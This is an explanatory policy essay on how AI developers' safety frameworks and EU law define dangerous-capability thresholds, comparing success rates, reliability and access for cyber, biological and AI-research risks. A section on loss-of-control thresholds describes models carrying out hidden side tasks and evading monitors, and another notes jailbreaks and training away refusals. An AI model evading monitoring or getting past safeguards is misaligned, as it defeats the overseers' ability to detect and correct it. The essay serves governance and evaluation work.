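# Possible, reliable or widely available: what AI capability thresholds measure

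## What does it mean to say that an AI model has a dangerous capability?

A capability threshold is a defined level of dangerous ability, such as being able to write working cyberattacks or coach a novice through making a biological weapon, at which an AI developer must add stronger safeguards. Developers set most of these thresholds themselves in frontier safety frameworks, which are published policies on what protections their most advanced ("frontier") models need for which abilities. Developers can sell a model that falls below the threshold with ordinary precautions, but reaching it adds cost and delay, and under some policies halts the release.

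Thresholds are usually statements about what a model can do, but "can" is a loose word. It applies to a model that has written one working attack in a week of trying, to one that succeeds nearly every time, and to one that writes attacks for anyone who pays for access. The likely harm differs a great deal between these cases, and readers of a safety framework may have to work out which of them a threshold covers.

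### The "if" and the "then"

Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) states a framework's rule as a conditional. If a model has some capability X, the developer must have certain safeguards Y in place, and must delay release or further development if they are not ready. In the paper's example, X is the ability to advise a malicious actor well enough to give them a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon. Y requires the developer to offer the model only in settings where a determined user would reliably fail to get that advice, and to store the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) where terrorists would be very unlikely to reach them. Neither requirement applies to a model without X, so people who expect X within a year can agree on the rule with people who never expect it.

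In practice the rule often has a second stage. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), from an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, describes a capability threshold followed by a test of whether safeguards make the remaining risk acceptable for deploying the model or training it further. OpenAI reached the first stage for cyberattacks in September 2026. Its *Path to Astra* announced that the model Astra met the company's "Critical" threshold and so required stronger safeguards. OpenAI says that, with suitable tools and access, Astra can discover new security flaws in many well-defended systems and work out attacks that use them without a human directing each step, but its description doesn't include a success rate.

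Anthropic published the first framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar ones within a few months, according to Anthropic (2026). At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies committed to publishing such policies, and four more joined later. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) found that the number of companies with frameworks had more than doubled during 2025, to at least twelve. By then, capability thresholds were the usual trigger in these frameworks. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) called them the most common type of threshold. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, the research organisation that introduced the concept, found them in nine of twelve published policies. California, New York and the European Union have since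 begun to require frontier developers to have such frameworks.

The policies are still changing. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, report that in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its implied promise to pause if it could not keep risks acceptable, but kept its existing protections. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting its own framework after Astra neared the Critical threshold. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that five large developers had fuller frameworks than before, but that these sometimes lack quantitative thresholds. When a threshold has no number, whoever applies the policy has to decide what "can" means.

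### From a risk to a test score

A threshold is based on a threat model, which describes who might use an AI system to cause harm, what harm they might cause, and by which steps. Analysts may start from a catastrophe and work back to what AI could contribute, or start from an ability and ask what harm it could lead to. The Frontier Model Forum recommends doing both. Google DeepMind derives its thresholds directly from threat models, setting each at the minimal set of capabilities an AI model would need for one of the foreseeable paths to severe harm.

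Suppose the threat model is a criminal gang that wants to break into hospital networks but has nobody who can write exploits, the code that uses a software flaw to break in. A developer therefore sets its threshold at "the model can write working exploits for widely used software". Testers give the model fifty tries at one server program and count the successes. The count is evidence of whether the model meets the threshold, and the threshold is a proxy for the risk. If the server program is much easier to attack than anything a hospital runs, a high count is weak evidence. And if the gang has no way to make money from a break-in, a working exploit would not help it much.

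The gap between score and threshold is partly deliberate. To settle the weapons question in the Carnegie Endowment primer, testers would have to give novices a model and basic equipment, tell them to build a weapon, and compare them with a group that had no model. Nobody can run that experiment, but testers can have people carry out harmless laboratory tasks of similar difficulty, or put a human expert in the model's place to learn where advice helps most. Most tests in 2024 were simpler still, consisting of chemistry and biology questions that are strictly easier than the real task. A model that fails an easy test is probably far from the threshold, but one that passes isn't necessarily near it. Once Anthropic's models passed most of the quick biology tests, the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests were too weak to show that it was high.

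The Frontier Model Forum compares four kinds of threshold. A compute threshold is based on the number of computing operations used in training. This is easy to measure, but it can miss small dangerous models and catch large harmless ones, so it works at best as a first filter. A risk threshold sets the acceptable probability and size of a harm, as aviation regulators do for catastrophic failures per flight hour. This is the most direct approach, but hardly anyone can estimate these figures for frontier AI because there is no record of past accidents. An outcome-based threshold depends on whether the model would uniquely enable someone to cause a specified harm. Capability thresholds are a compromise, because capabilities are more closely tied to harm than compute is and easier to test than risk. The Forum calls capabilities an "indirect proxy for risk" and warns that they may not reflect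 how people use a system after release.

### One exploit in fifty tries

Suppose one of the fifty tries at the server program produces a working exploit. The developer then improves the model, and the next version succeeds in 45 of 50 tries. Months later, the developer sells that version without safeguards, and any subscriber can get a working exploit for ten dollars. The statement "The model can write exploits" is equally true at all three stages.

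A model that writes a working exploit once in fifty tries has the ability in the sense that it can do the task at least once under some conditions. A patient expert could already do harm with it by testing each candidate on a private copy of the server program and throwing away the failures. This takes fifty tries on average, and the exploit that passes works as well as one from a better model. An attacker who gets only one attempt at a live system has a 2 percent chance of success. The gang in the threat model gains very little, because no one in it can tell a good exploit from a bad one.

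Once the model succeeds in 45 of 50 attempts, the ability has become reliable. Reliability is how often the model succeeds when it tries, under stated conditions. The gang can now use the first answer it gets, if it can get access to the model. Reliability matters even more when a model must carry out several steps by itself. An attack that needs five steps in a row succeeds about 59 percent of the time if each step has a 90 percent chance of success, but only about three times in a billion if each has a 2 percent chance.

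The ten-dollar subscription makes the capability more accessible without changing the model. Accessibility means who can obtain the capability in practice, given their skill, money and permissions and the safeguards in place. Before the sale, the people to worry about were the developer's staff and anyone who could steal the weights. Afterwards, they include every subscriber. Reliability also affects the price of using the capability. If each attempt costs nine dollars, a working exploit costs ten dollars on average at a 90 percent success rate, but 450 dollars at one success in fifty. The marginal risk, meaning the risk this model adds to what people can already do, depends on the alternatives. It may be small if a free model already writes the same exploits.

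The steps need not come in this order. A developer could release the weights of the model that succeeds once in fifty attempts for anyone to download, which would make an unreliable ability widely available. A price cut or a newly discovered way around a filter can also suddenly widen access without changing the model, so its test score stays the same.

### Who has drawn these lines before

The division into existence, reliability and accessibility is a way to identify what a given threshold or test result is about. Much of it comes from earlier work. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 guide from the Washington think tank CSIS, defines a capability as dangerous when it weakens an obstacle on a credible path to harm. The capability is significantly dangerous when it lets more people cause the harm or substantially raises the speed, scale, reliability or concealment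 with which they can do it. This definition covers reliability and access, and adds speed, scale and concealment, which the three-way division leaves out.

In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, the philosophers Harding and Sharadin (2024) argue that a model has a capability when it would reliably succeed if it "tried". On this view, a model that produced a working exploit once in fifty attempts would not normally count as having that capability. But they allow that the required reliability depends on the ability, and that even a single case of a harmful one, such as producing hate speech, may be cause for concern. They also distinguish what a model can do from what users can do with it. Inexperienced programmers might be able to make malware with a model that cannot make it alone.

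Their paper contains a good argument against taking "at least once" literally. A program that picks every word at random would, given enough tries, print any exploit ever written, but nobody would say it has hacking skill. The definition therefore needs a minimum success rate, and researchers set that minimum at different levels. Two papers on how training improves language models' reasoning use cutoffs that give different results for the model in the example, which has a success rate of one in fifty, or 0.02. In *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025), a question lies within a model's capability if a single attempt succeeds with a probability above a small cutoff, typically between 0.001 and 0.01, so the model qualifies. In *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026), the cutoff is about 0.023, because a model with no success in 128 tries has, at 95 percent confidence, a true rate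 below roughly 3/128. Any rate below the cutoff counts as effectively zero, so the model narrowly fails to qualify.

Reliability can mean more than a success rate. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) treats it as independent of raw capability and finds that, across 15 models, recent gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability. One of the paper's measures is consistency, computed for each task as (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs that succeed. A model that succeeds in one run out of fifty scores 0.92, while a model that succeeds in 45 scores only 0.64, because the weaker model fails so predictably. Predictable failure is useful to a company deciding whether to trust an assistant, but the plain success rate is more useful for judging whether a model is dangerous.

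Even the plain success rate can hide how reliably a model solves each task. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) separates tasks that a model solves on every attempt from tasks that it solves only on some. In a constructed example with ten tasks and four attempts at each, a model that used to solve nine tasks on every attempt can still solve all nine, but only on some attempts. The difference matters for exploits. One success in fifty could come from fifty tries at one program, or from one try at each of fifty programs. In the second case, the model might be able to break the one program it succeeded on every time.

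*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes an "access effect", in which better hardware and algorithms lower the cost of training a model to a given level of performance, so more actors can afford it. For example, training an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy on a standard test cost over 1,000 dollars in 2017 and about 5 dollars in 2021. Pilz, Heim and Brown expect dangerous capabilities to appear first at the developers that spend the most on computing and then spread, so for a time a capability would exist but few people would have it.

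### Drawing the ability out, and holding it back

A model's success rate depends on the conditions of the test. A model that produces one working exploit in fifty attempts may produce ten if testers change the prompt, add a debugging tool, train it a little on similar problems or let several copies work together. Testers call this elicitation. Tech Policy Press' *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* describes a threshold as the point at which dangerous scenarios "become possible". It cites a study in which a team of AI agents did 4.3 times as well as a single agent on a test of finding software vulnerabilities. A developer that tests with a plain prompt may therefore miss an ability that a more patient attacker would find. The Carnegie Endowment primer recommends giving the job to experienced researchers, with time and resources to get the best performance they can. Seven of the twelve policies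 that METR compared include some commitment to elicitation. Testers can also overestimate an ability. A model that reproduces a memorised, published exploit 45 times in 50 may still fail against a program it has not seen.

Safeguards make elicitation harder. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, filter what users type and what models answer, and guard the weights against theft. A model that refuses might score zero in fifty even if it could do the task. Users have repeatedly found "jailbreaks", patterns of dialogue that get a model to stop refusing, and anyone who holds the weights can train the refusals away, so testers often use a version of the model that does not refuse. OpenAI, for example, judged "pre-mitigation" versions of its deep research system to be close to giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats.

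Refusing is a propensity, something a model tends to do, while a capability is something it can do when someone directs it to or when it sets out to. Under the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, developers must define their risk tiers by capabilities and may also include propensities.

Testing a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests gives evidence about whether a capability exists and how reliable it is, but almost none about what an ordinary subscriber could get. To measure that, developers need a "red team" to attack the finished product and try to get past its safeguards. If a developer put a filter in front of the ten-dollar exploit service and no red team got anything through, the model would still write a working exploit 45 times in 50 for the developer's staff and for anyone who stole the weights.

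## What do the AI companies' thresholds require: one success, steady performance or wide access?

Most of the thresholds that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have published describe a model that "can" do something dangerous or "provides" help with it, without specifying how often it must succeed. Other conditions vary by risk. Biology thresholds usually specify what kind of person gets the help. Cyber thresholds depend more on how many systems a model can break into and how much of the work it does alone. Several thresholds for AI research depend on results over months or years. Meta publishes a success rate for a dangerous ability, but uses it to decide which models need harder tests.

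### The texts now in force

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds, High and Critical, for each of three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. A model reaches High if it significantly increases the risk of severe harm through an existing route, and Critical if it opens a route to such harm that has no real precedent. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

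The two levels also differ in when safeguards are required. OpenAI must secure a High model while developing it and have safeguards ready before releasing it. A Critical model needs safeguards during development as well, even if OpenAI has no plans to release it. In all three areas, the framework requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. This rule therefore applies whether or not anyone outside the company can use the model.

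This is the framework's second version, and a third is on the way. The first dates from December 2023, according to *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, an entry in AGORA's database of AI policies. When OpenAI confirmed the rewrite in August 2026, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) noted that most of the document went back to 2023 and that models were now approaching or reaching its Critical thresholds. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI promised a framework that would connect the safeguards for training and deployment, but it did not propose new thresholds. In late September, OpenAI was still working on a framework for its new training practices, according to its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. It does not appear to have published a replacement by early December, and it used the 2025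 thresholds when it rated Astra Critical.

In May, OpenAI also published a document for regulators, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company complies with frontier AI rules in California and the European Union (OpenAI, 2026). It describes the Preparedness Framework as still the foundation of OpenAI's approach. It sorts models into three tiers, and for cyber and biology the upper two mostly repeat the Preparedness Framework's High and Critical wording. But it defines the harm at stake much more broadly, to include a single incident with more than 50 deaths or a billion dollars in losses. The two documents therefore use nearly the same description of an ability for very different amounts of harm.

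The other three companies revised their texts in the spring of 2026. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) reached version 3.1 in April, almost two years after the first version. Its Critical Capability Levels mark a heightened risk of severe harm, and its new Tracked Capability Levels mark a risk of significant but less than severe harm. The same label can mean different things at different companies. For example, Google's "Critical" level for biology is closer to OpenAI's High than to OpenAI's Critical.

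Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, also from April 2026, replaces a text from February 2025. The old version asked whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe scenario, meaning that it was an essential controlling factor. The main test is now whether the model could "substantially contribute", meaning that it is a material factor. A model can therefore reach the threshold even if an attacker could have managed without it, so more models should reach it. Meta also softened the consequences. The instruction for a High model changed from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations", and for a Critical model from "Stop" to "Develop with Mitigations".

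Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026 and has amended it three times since, most recently on 26 May with version 3.3. Two of the amendments changed threshold wording, one for AI research and one for novel weapons.

### Who gets the help: biological and chemical weapons

OpenAI rates a model High in biology if it can help "novice" actors create known biological or chemical threats. A novice is anyone with a basic relevant technical background. The help must be "meaningful" and "counterfactual", so it must add something significant to what the same person could do with unlimited use of the tools available in 2021.

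"Novice" in OpenAI's threshold mainly describes skill rather than access. A model that only OpenAI's staff can run meets the threshold if a novice would succeed with it. The word also implies some reliability, because a novice often cannot recognize and discard a wrong protocol. How much reliability is unclear. Suppose that one novice in a hundred would succeed with 2021 tools, and that either three or sixty would succeed with the model. OpenAI could call the help meaningful in either case. But the harm it associates with this threshold is a rise in the likelihood and frequency of terrorist attacks, and sixty successes would raise the frequency far more than three.

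A model can reach Critical in biology in two ways. It can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, comparable to a new pathogen in the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's category for the most dangerous agents. Or, once connected to tools and equipment, it can carry out the full engineering or synthesis cycle of a regulated or novel biological threat "without human intervention". The first route involves a skilled user, and a single success could be enough. The second doesn't depend on the user's skill. Neither route specifies a required success rate, but a full cycle has many steps, so a model that often fails at single steps would seldom finish one.

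OpenAI's thresholds move from many unskilled people with known weapons at High to a few skilled people with more dangerous weapons at Critical. Meta's biological outcomes follow a similar progression. In the first, "small cells" of people with low or moderate skill use existing medium-impact weapons. In the second, a well-resourced group of highly skilled people produces a high-impact agent equivalent to a known one. In the third, a group with extensive resources develops an agent with new capabilities. Meta rates a model High if deploying it could contribute substantially to any of these scenarios, so the user's skill does not decide the rating.

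Anthropic likewise separates known weapons (CB-1) from novel ones (CB-2). It frames CB-2 as a matter of replacing rare expert talent, which brings in access by naming the resource a group lacks rather than the group that would benefit. An earlier version, added in March 2025, named the group by covering models that could substantially help moderately resourced state programmes, which have money and staff. In May 2026 Anthropic revised the novel-weapons threshold to "better track the threat model of concern".

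Google's level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons names both the actor and the harm. The model must give "low to medium resourced actors" enough uplift in Google's reference scenarios to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". Expected harm is the probability of each outcome multiplied by its size, added up over the outcomes. In a simplified form:

additional expected harm = *N* × (*p*₁ − *p*₀) × *H*

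Here *N* is the number of groups that try, *p*₀ is each group's chance of success without generative AI, *p*₁ is its chance with the model, and *H* is the harm from one successful attack. The model adds two attacks on average if it raises the chance of success from 0.1 to 0.3 percent for a thousand amateur groups, or from 10 to 30 percent for ten better-equipped groups. The formula needs both a success rate and a number of users, so Google's threshold includes reliability and accessibility in a way that the word "can" does not. However, nobody outside Google can check the result, because the framework gives no figure for "severe" or for the number of actors.

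All these thresholds need a baseline, since help only counts if people could not have got it anyway. OpenAI's baseline is the tools available in 2021, and Google's is a world without generative AI. With a fixed baseline, a model can cross the threshold even if a free model already gives the same help. Companies consider that separately, when they judge marginal risk. Meta is less consistent. It tracks only outcomes that are out of reach "without access to general-purpose AI", but it defines an uplift study as a comparison with people who have the internet, textbooks and existing AI models. A new model that is only as good as last year's would show a large effect compared with having no general-purpose AI, but almost none compared with having existing models.

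OpenAI uses a similar "net new" test one step earlier, to decide which risks to track. The outcome must not have been achievable with existing tools at that scale, by that actor or at that cost. Of the five criteria for tracking a risk, this one relates most closely to accessibility. Even if a state laboratory could make a certain agent in 2021, the outcome counts as new if a lone novice can now make that agent, or if the price has fallen far enough. OpenAI drew on Meta's first framework for these criteria, and Meta still uses almost the same test.

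### How many targets, and how much alone: cyberattacks

Under OpenAI's framework, a model is High in cyber if it removes the bottlenecks that keep attackers from scaling up, either by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened" targets or by automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws that would be useful in a real operation. Attackers can automate an unreliable process, even though "automating" suggests steady performance. If a model succeeds only once in fifty tries, a program can check each attempt and discard the failures with no person watching.

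The online post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* calls this threshold vague and objects to its reliance on automation, arguing that AI could give human hackers an enormous boost well before it automates their work. This is a fair criticism of the two examples, but OpenAI writes that the model removes bottlenecks "including by" automation, which leaves room for other ways of removing them. Under a generous reading, a model that made each human attacker twenty times faster could count, but that would depend on the people who apply the policy.

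Critical has two routes as well. On the first, a model with tools can find and develop "functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels" in many hardened, critical systems that are in real use, without human intervention. A zero-day is a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about. Nearly every word narrows the condition:

- "Functional" means that the exploit has to work, so a report of a possible flaw is not enough.
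- "Hardened" and "critical" rule out easy targets, such as the deliberately weak programs in many tests.
- "All severity levels" requires a range of flaws, from minor ones to those that give an attacker full control.
- "Many" requires success on more than one or two systems.
- "Without human intervention" requires the model to do the work by itself.

None of these words specifies how often an attempt must succeed. The closest, "many", refers to the number of systems. Suppose a model has a 2 percent chance per attempt of breaking into each of a hundred hardened systems, and testers give it 200 independent attempts at each. On average, it would break into about 98 of them. Another model succeeds nine times in ten on three of the systems and never on the other 97. The second model is more reliable on the few systems it can break into, but OpenAI's wording fits the first much better because it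 breaks into many.

The second route requires a model that can devise and carry out new attack strategies from start to finish against hardened targets, given only a high-level goal. This wording doesn't include "many", so on a literal reading a model could qualify with a couple of successful operations, as long as the strategies were new and the targets well defended. The same post says that the Critical threshold "sounds extremely high", which describes the first route better than the second.

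OpenAI's public summaries are looser than the framework. The summary it gave with Astra's rating requires only that no person guide "each step", so someone might still choose the targets or help when the model gets stuck. It also leaves out the severity levels. The summary does not replace the rule, but it is probably the version most people read.

OpenAI's new document for regulators adds two things to the tier that corresponds to the Preparedness Framework's High cyber threshold. The model has to help "small organizations", which specifies a type of user, and the examples include "consistency in operations", which attackers need in order to do more damage or stay hidden. Because consistency appears only among the examples, it is unclear whether a model could reach the tier without it.

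Google's cyber level has the shortest definition. It is reached when a model provides "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks" to cause additional expected harm at severe scale. The definition doesn't specify a type of actor or target, or require the model to act alone. "Sufficient" is close to circular, since the uplift is sufficient if the harm is severe. This wording is flexible enough to cover a human hacker with a very good AI assistant, which OpenAI's wording may miss, but it gives testers very little that is specific to measure.

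Meta gives testers more. Its cyber scenarios include the compromise of an organisation whose security is typical of its kind, for much less money or time than attackers would need without frontier AI, and the discovery and exploitation of flaws that would take a team of human experts a month or more to find. Testing starts with simple "capture the flag" challenges, in which the model must get into a vulnerable machine or solve a security puzzle to find a hidden piece of text. If a model scores below 75 percent at pass@10 in every category, Meta rates it moderate or lower and stops there. Pass@10 is the probability that at least one of ten attempts succeeds. If every attempt had the same independent chance, 75 percent at pass@10 would correspond to about 13 percent for a single attempt. A model that reaches the mark in any category gets a provisional High rating until it has taken harder tests.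 (One sentence in Meta's text seems to send models that fall below the mark to the harder tests, but the rules around it make the intention clear.)

For the final High rating, Meta requires "reliable and consistent success" on realistic and very difficult challenges, but a model could satisfy the examples that follow with a single success. In the first example, the model completes at least one attack on a simulated corporate network from start to finish without setting off the standard defences. This is measured at pass@10, which means one success in ten attempts is enough. A model with a 2 percent chance per attempt would have an 18 percent chance of breaking into a given network within ten attempts, and a 64 percent chance of breaking into at least one network if the test suite had five. In the second example, Meta obtains working code for an agent that exploits one critical flaw in popular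 software.

Meta also considers access in the rating itself, because it rates and tests a model for a particular form of deployment. For internal use, it tests the base model. For a paid service, it adds the tools customers might attach, and for open weights it also fine-tunes the model, as outsiders could. The same model could therefore be rated High as a download and Moderate as a service. Meta may also consider what misuse would cost and whether an attacker could get computing power, restricted materials or a laboratory. Google considers the scope of a release too, but mostly after a model has crossed the threshold, when it decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

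### Results that have to last: AI research

The thresholds for AI research address a different kind of danger, which is that a model could speed up AI development and bring new dangerous capabilities faster than anyone can prepare for them. One brilliant result would not do this, so these thresholds mostly refer to a sustained contribution.

A model reaches OpenAI's High level if its impact equals giving every OpenAI researcher a highly capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, relative to how they worked in 2024. An assistant whose work was usually wrong would not have that impact, so the comparison implies fairly steady performance. "Every" also implies wide use inside the company, though nobody outside it needs to have access to the model.

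OpenAI defines the Critical level, fully automated AI research, by either of two indicators. The leading indicator is a "superhuman research-scientist agent". The lagging indicator is a generation's worth of improvement, such as that from OpenAI's model o1 to its successor o3, in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 (four weeks, in OpenAI's example). The company must be able to keep up this pace for several months, so one four-week generation is not enough. This is the clearest requirement for sustained performance in the Preparedness Framework, but by the time OpenAI could confirm it, research would have been running at five times the old speed for months. The leading indicator could give earlier warning, but someone would have to judge what counts as superhuman.

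Anthropic's threshold has moved from particular tasks towards the overall rate of progress. In October 2024, it still referred to a benchmark of tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. In March 2025, Anthropic set two levels, one for fully automating entry-level AI research and one for dramatically speeding up the growth of AI capabilities. Version 3.0, in February 2026, described AI that could compress two years of progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one. Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling either overall progress in AI capabilities or researchers' productivity.

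In April, version 3.1 settled on the first meaning. Anthropic says this did not significantly change the policy, but the two readings can lead to different conclusions. If researchers write code twice as fast but wait just as long for chips to run their experiments, their coding productivity doubles while progress hardly changes. The reading Anthropic chose is usually harder to satisfy, and it is harder to test in advance because it concerns a whole field's output over a year.

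Google goes furthest in this direction. A model reaches its first AI research level when it "has been used to accelerate AI development" and progress has become substantially faster than in the past. This is the only threshold in Google's framework that depends on what has already happened rather than on what a model provides or can do. An unused model would not meet it, even if it could double the pace of research.

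Google argues that its own rate of progress is good evidence of what a model can do in AI research, because it does not expect anyone to try much harder than Google itself to draw out those abilities. With biological weapons or cyberattacks, it says, outsiders may try much harder than its testers, so the tests have to be cautious. This reasoning is reasonable, but the evidence has the same weakness as OpenAI's lagging indicator. Google partly makes up for this with "alert thresholds", set slightly below its Critical levels to warn it before a model reaches them.

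Google's second research level is again about ability. It requires a model that "can fully automate" the work of any Google team that works on improving AI, at roughly the same total cost as the people. "Any" could mean one team or every team, which would be very different achievements. The cost condition also sets an indirect minimum for reliability. A model that succeeds once in a hundred attempts needs a hundred attempts' worth of computing, plus the time to find the good one, so it will cost more than the team it replaces unless each attempt is very cheap.

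Meta's more demanding test is whether a model can complete research tasks representative of a senior Meta engineer's work, or whether AI progress is substantially faster than before. Meta suggests treating progress as having sped up if the model reaches the top of at least two recent benchmarks in each of several fields within six months of their release. Outsiders could check this, but it would not show what caused the speedup, since a company that bought far more chips might see the same pattern.

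### "Reliably" and "consistently": evading oversight

Words such as "consistently" and "reliably" are most common in the thresholds for loss of control, which cover models that might evade or disable the systems that monitor them. Meta asks whether a model can "consistently" carry out a hidden side task alongside its main task, and then whether it can get past monitoring "with high consistency". In the second tier of OpenAI's document for regulators, a model can "reliably evade detection" across a variety of evaluation methods. The companies may look for consistency here because a model that evades its monitors one time in ten would normally be caught early. Google's exploratory threshold for manipulation similarly covers models that can "systematically" change people's beliefs and behaviour.

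In OpenAI's third tier, "reliably" describes the monitoring instead of the model. Monitoring "cannot reliably detect or rule out" that the model is evading human control. If a model slips past its monitor one time in ten, it does not reliably evade detection and so falls short of the second tier on that point, but the monitor may already be unreliable enough to meet the third tier's condition. The third tier is still much harder to reach overall, since the model must also outperform the best human experts at most complex projects. OpenAI calls these tiers exploratory, except those on self-improvement.

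The table sorts the main thresholds for weapons, cyberattacks and AI research by the words that decide them.

| Company and threshold | What has to be true, in short | Main dimension | Deciding words |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High biology | A novice can make a known weapon with the model's help | Existence, for an unskilled user | "novice", "meaningful" |
| OpenAI, Critical biology | An expert can develop a new agent, or the model completes the whole cycle alone | Existence | "an expert", "without human intervention" |
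| Anthropic, CB-2 | The model can take the place of rare experts on novel weapons | Existence, with wider access to expertise | replacing rare talent |
| Google, weapons uplift | Modestly resourced groups can do severe additional harm | Reliability and accessibility, through expected harm | "low to medium resourced" |
| Meta, biology | The deployed model is a material factor in one of several attack scenarios | Accessibility and existence | "substantially contribute" |
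| OpenAI, High cyber | The model removes limits on the scale of attacks | Some reliability implied | "automating", "scaling" |
| OpenAI, Critical cyber | The model exploits unknown flaws in many hardened systems, or runs new kinds of attack alone | Existence; breadth on the first route | "many", "all severity levels" |
| Google, cyber uplift | The model's help leads to severe additional harm | Reliability and accessibility, through expected harm | "sufficient uplift" |
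| Meta, cyber | The model succeeds on realistic, difficult attacks | Reliability in the rule, existence in the examples | "reliable and consistent", "at least one" |
| OpenAI, High self-improvement | Every OpenAI researcher gains the equivalent of a good engineer | Some reliability implied | "every" |
| OpenAI, Critical self-improvement | A superhuman research agent exists, or research runs five times faster for months | Existence or sustained results | "sustainably for several months" |
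| Anthropic, AI research | AI compresses two years of progress into one | Sustained results | "a single year" |
| Google, research acceleration | Use of the model has already sped up AI progress | Observed use | "has been used" |
| Google, research automation | The model can do a team's work at a similar cost | Existence, with a limit on cost | "fully automate", "comparable" |
| Meta, AI research | The model does a senior engineer's research tasks, or progress speeds up | Existence or sustained results | "representative", "accelerating" |

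### What takes the place of a success rate

The frameworks contain many numbers, but few are success rates that a model must reach on a dangerous task. OpenAI gives amounts of harm and a speed-up in research, and Anthropic also gives a speed-up. Besides its 75 percent mark, Meta gives figures for the safeguards a model needs once it has crossed a threshold. In its biology example, the model must refuse or answer safely at least 80 percent of the time on a set of dangerous questions. When users try common ways around the safeguards, the minimum is 40 percent, so up to 60 percent of those answers could be unsafe. Meta calls the figures illustrative and says it may raise them for more capable models.

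When a threshold doesn't specify a success rate, the company still has to choose a passing score for its tests. OpenAI sets these scores in advance for tests that stand in for the real danger, but its framework does not list them. OpenAI's final decision is a "holistic judgment" that also draws on outside experts and on people who try to misuse the model. Google acknowledges that its assessments will often be partly subjective. A reader who knows only the published threshold therefore cannot tell which test result would cross it.

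The companies' testing rules give some indication of how they understand "can". OpenAI treats the result of a single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model may do in real use. Google adds tools and extra computing to its tests to approximate the systems others will build with the model. Meta aims for "maximum elicitation" and usually tests a version without safeguards. A company interested in typical performance would not need these methods. They are ways to find the most a model can do, which is how one would test whether a capability exists.

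A model can also count as over a threshold because its developer cannot rule this out. OpenAI's document for regulators says that the company has sometimes treated models this way, even without direct evidence. It took the first step towards Astra's rating on the same basis. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on 7 August that the company could not rule out critical abilities, more than three weeks before it concluded that Astra had them. Google includes this rule in its lower threshold for stealth, which a model reaches when Google "cannot rule out" that it could significantly undermine human control. Meta does the same for models that might evade monitoring, right after asking for "high consistency". A model could therefore cross Meta's threshold without having shown any consistency, if Meta's tests were too weak to rule out the ability.

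## How do safety institutes, standards bodies and laws set the trigger?

Public rules rarely name a dangerous capability and set a limit on it. The European Union, California and New York identify the most advanced models mainly by the computing power used to train them, then leave each developer to write its own capability thresholds. Industry and research groups have drafted shared thresholds for biological weapons and a few other risks, but no company has to adopt them. The British and American government institutes that test AI models report what a model can do, but not when it needs stronger safeguards.

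### Computing power as a first filter

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". A model is in this class if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. This test compares a model with other models rather than with a fixed level of danger. A model that writes working exploits could be at the frontier one year and well behind it the next, even though its ability to write them hasn't changed.

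Nobody has to test a model to put it in this class. *Article 51*, in the European Commission's text as amended up to July 2026, contains a presumption that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the single steps of arithmetic that chips carry out. *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, from the EU's Joint Research Centre, presents two ways to estimate the total. One starts from the model, and a common rule of thumb for it is:

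training operations ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*

Here *N* is the number of parameters, or weights, and *D* is the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training text. For each token, the computer does roughly two operations per parameter to make a prediction and four to correct it. A model with 100 billion parameters that trains on 15 trillion tokens therefore uses about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the 10²⁵ threshold. A model twice that size, trained on the same text, would exceed it. The other method calculates the total from the hardware. A company running 20,000 chips at 40 percent of their top speed of 10¹⁵ operations per second each would reach 10²⁵ operations in about two weeks.

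The main advantage of a compute threshold is that a developer can do either calculation before training starts. Developers must notify the European Commission as soon as they know they are developing one of the most advanced models (*The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*). Regulators can then focus on a few companies, and small developers avoid the cost of tests that their models would almost certainly pass.

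But the total doesn't directly measure whether a model has a particular capability, how reliable that capability is or who can access it. Recital 111, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the Act's articles, calls training compute "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities", referring to general capabilities. Two models could be trained with the same number of operations, one mostly on computer code and the other mostly on novels, and differ greatly in how well they write exploits. The total also stays the same when a developer makes the model available to the public.

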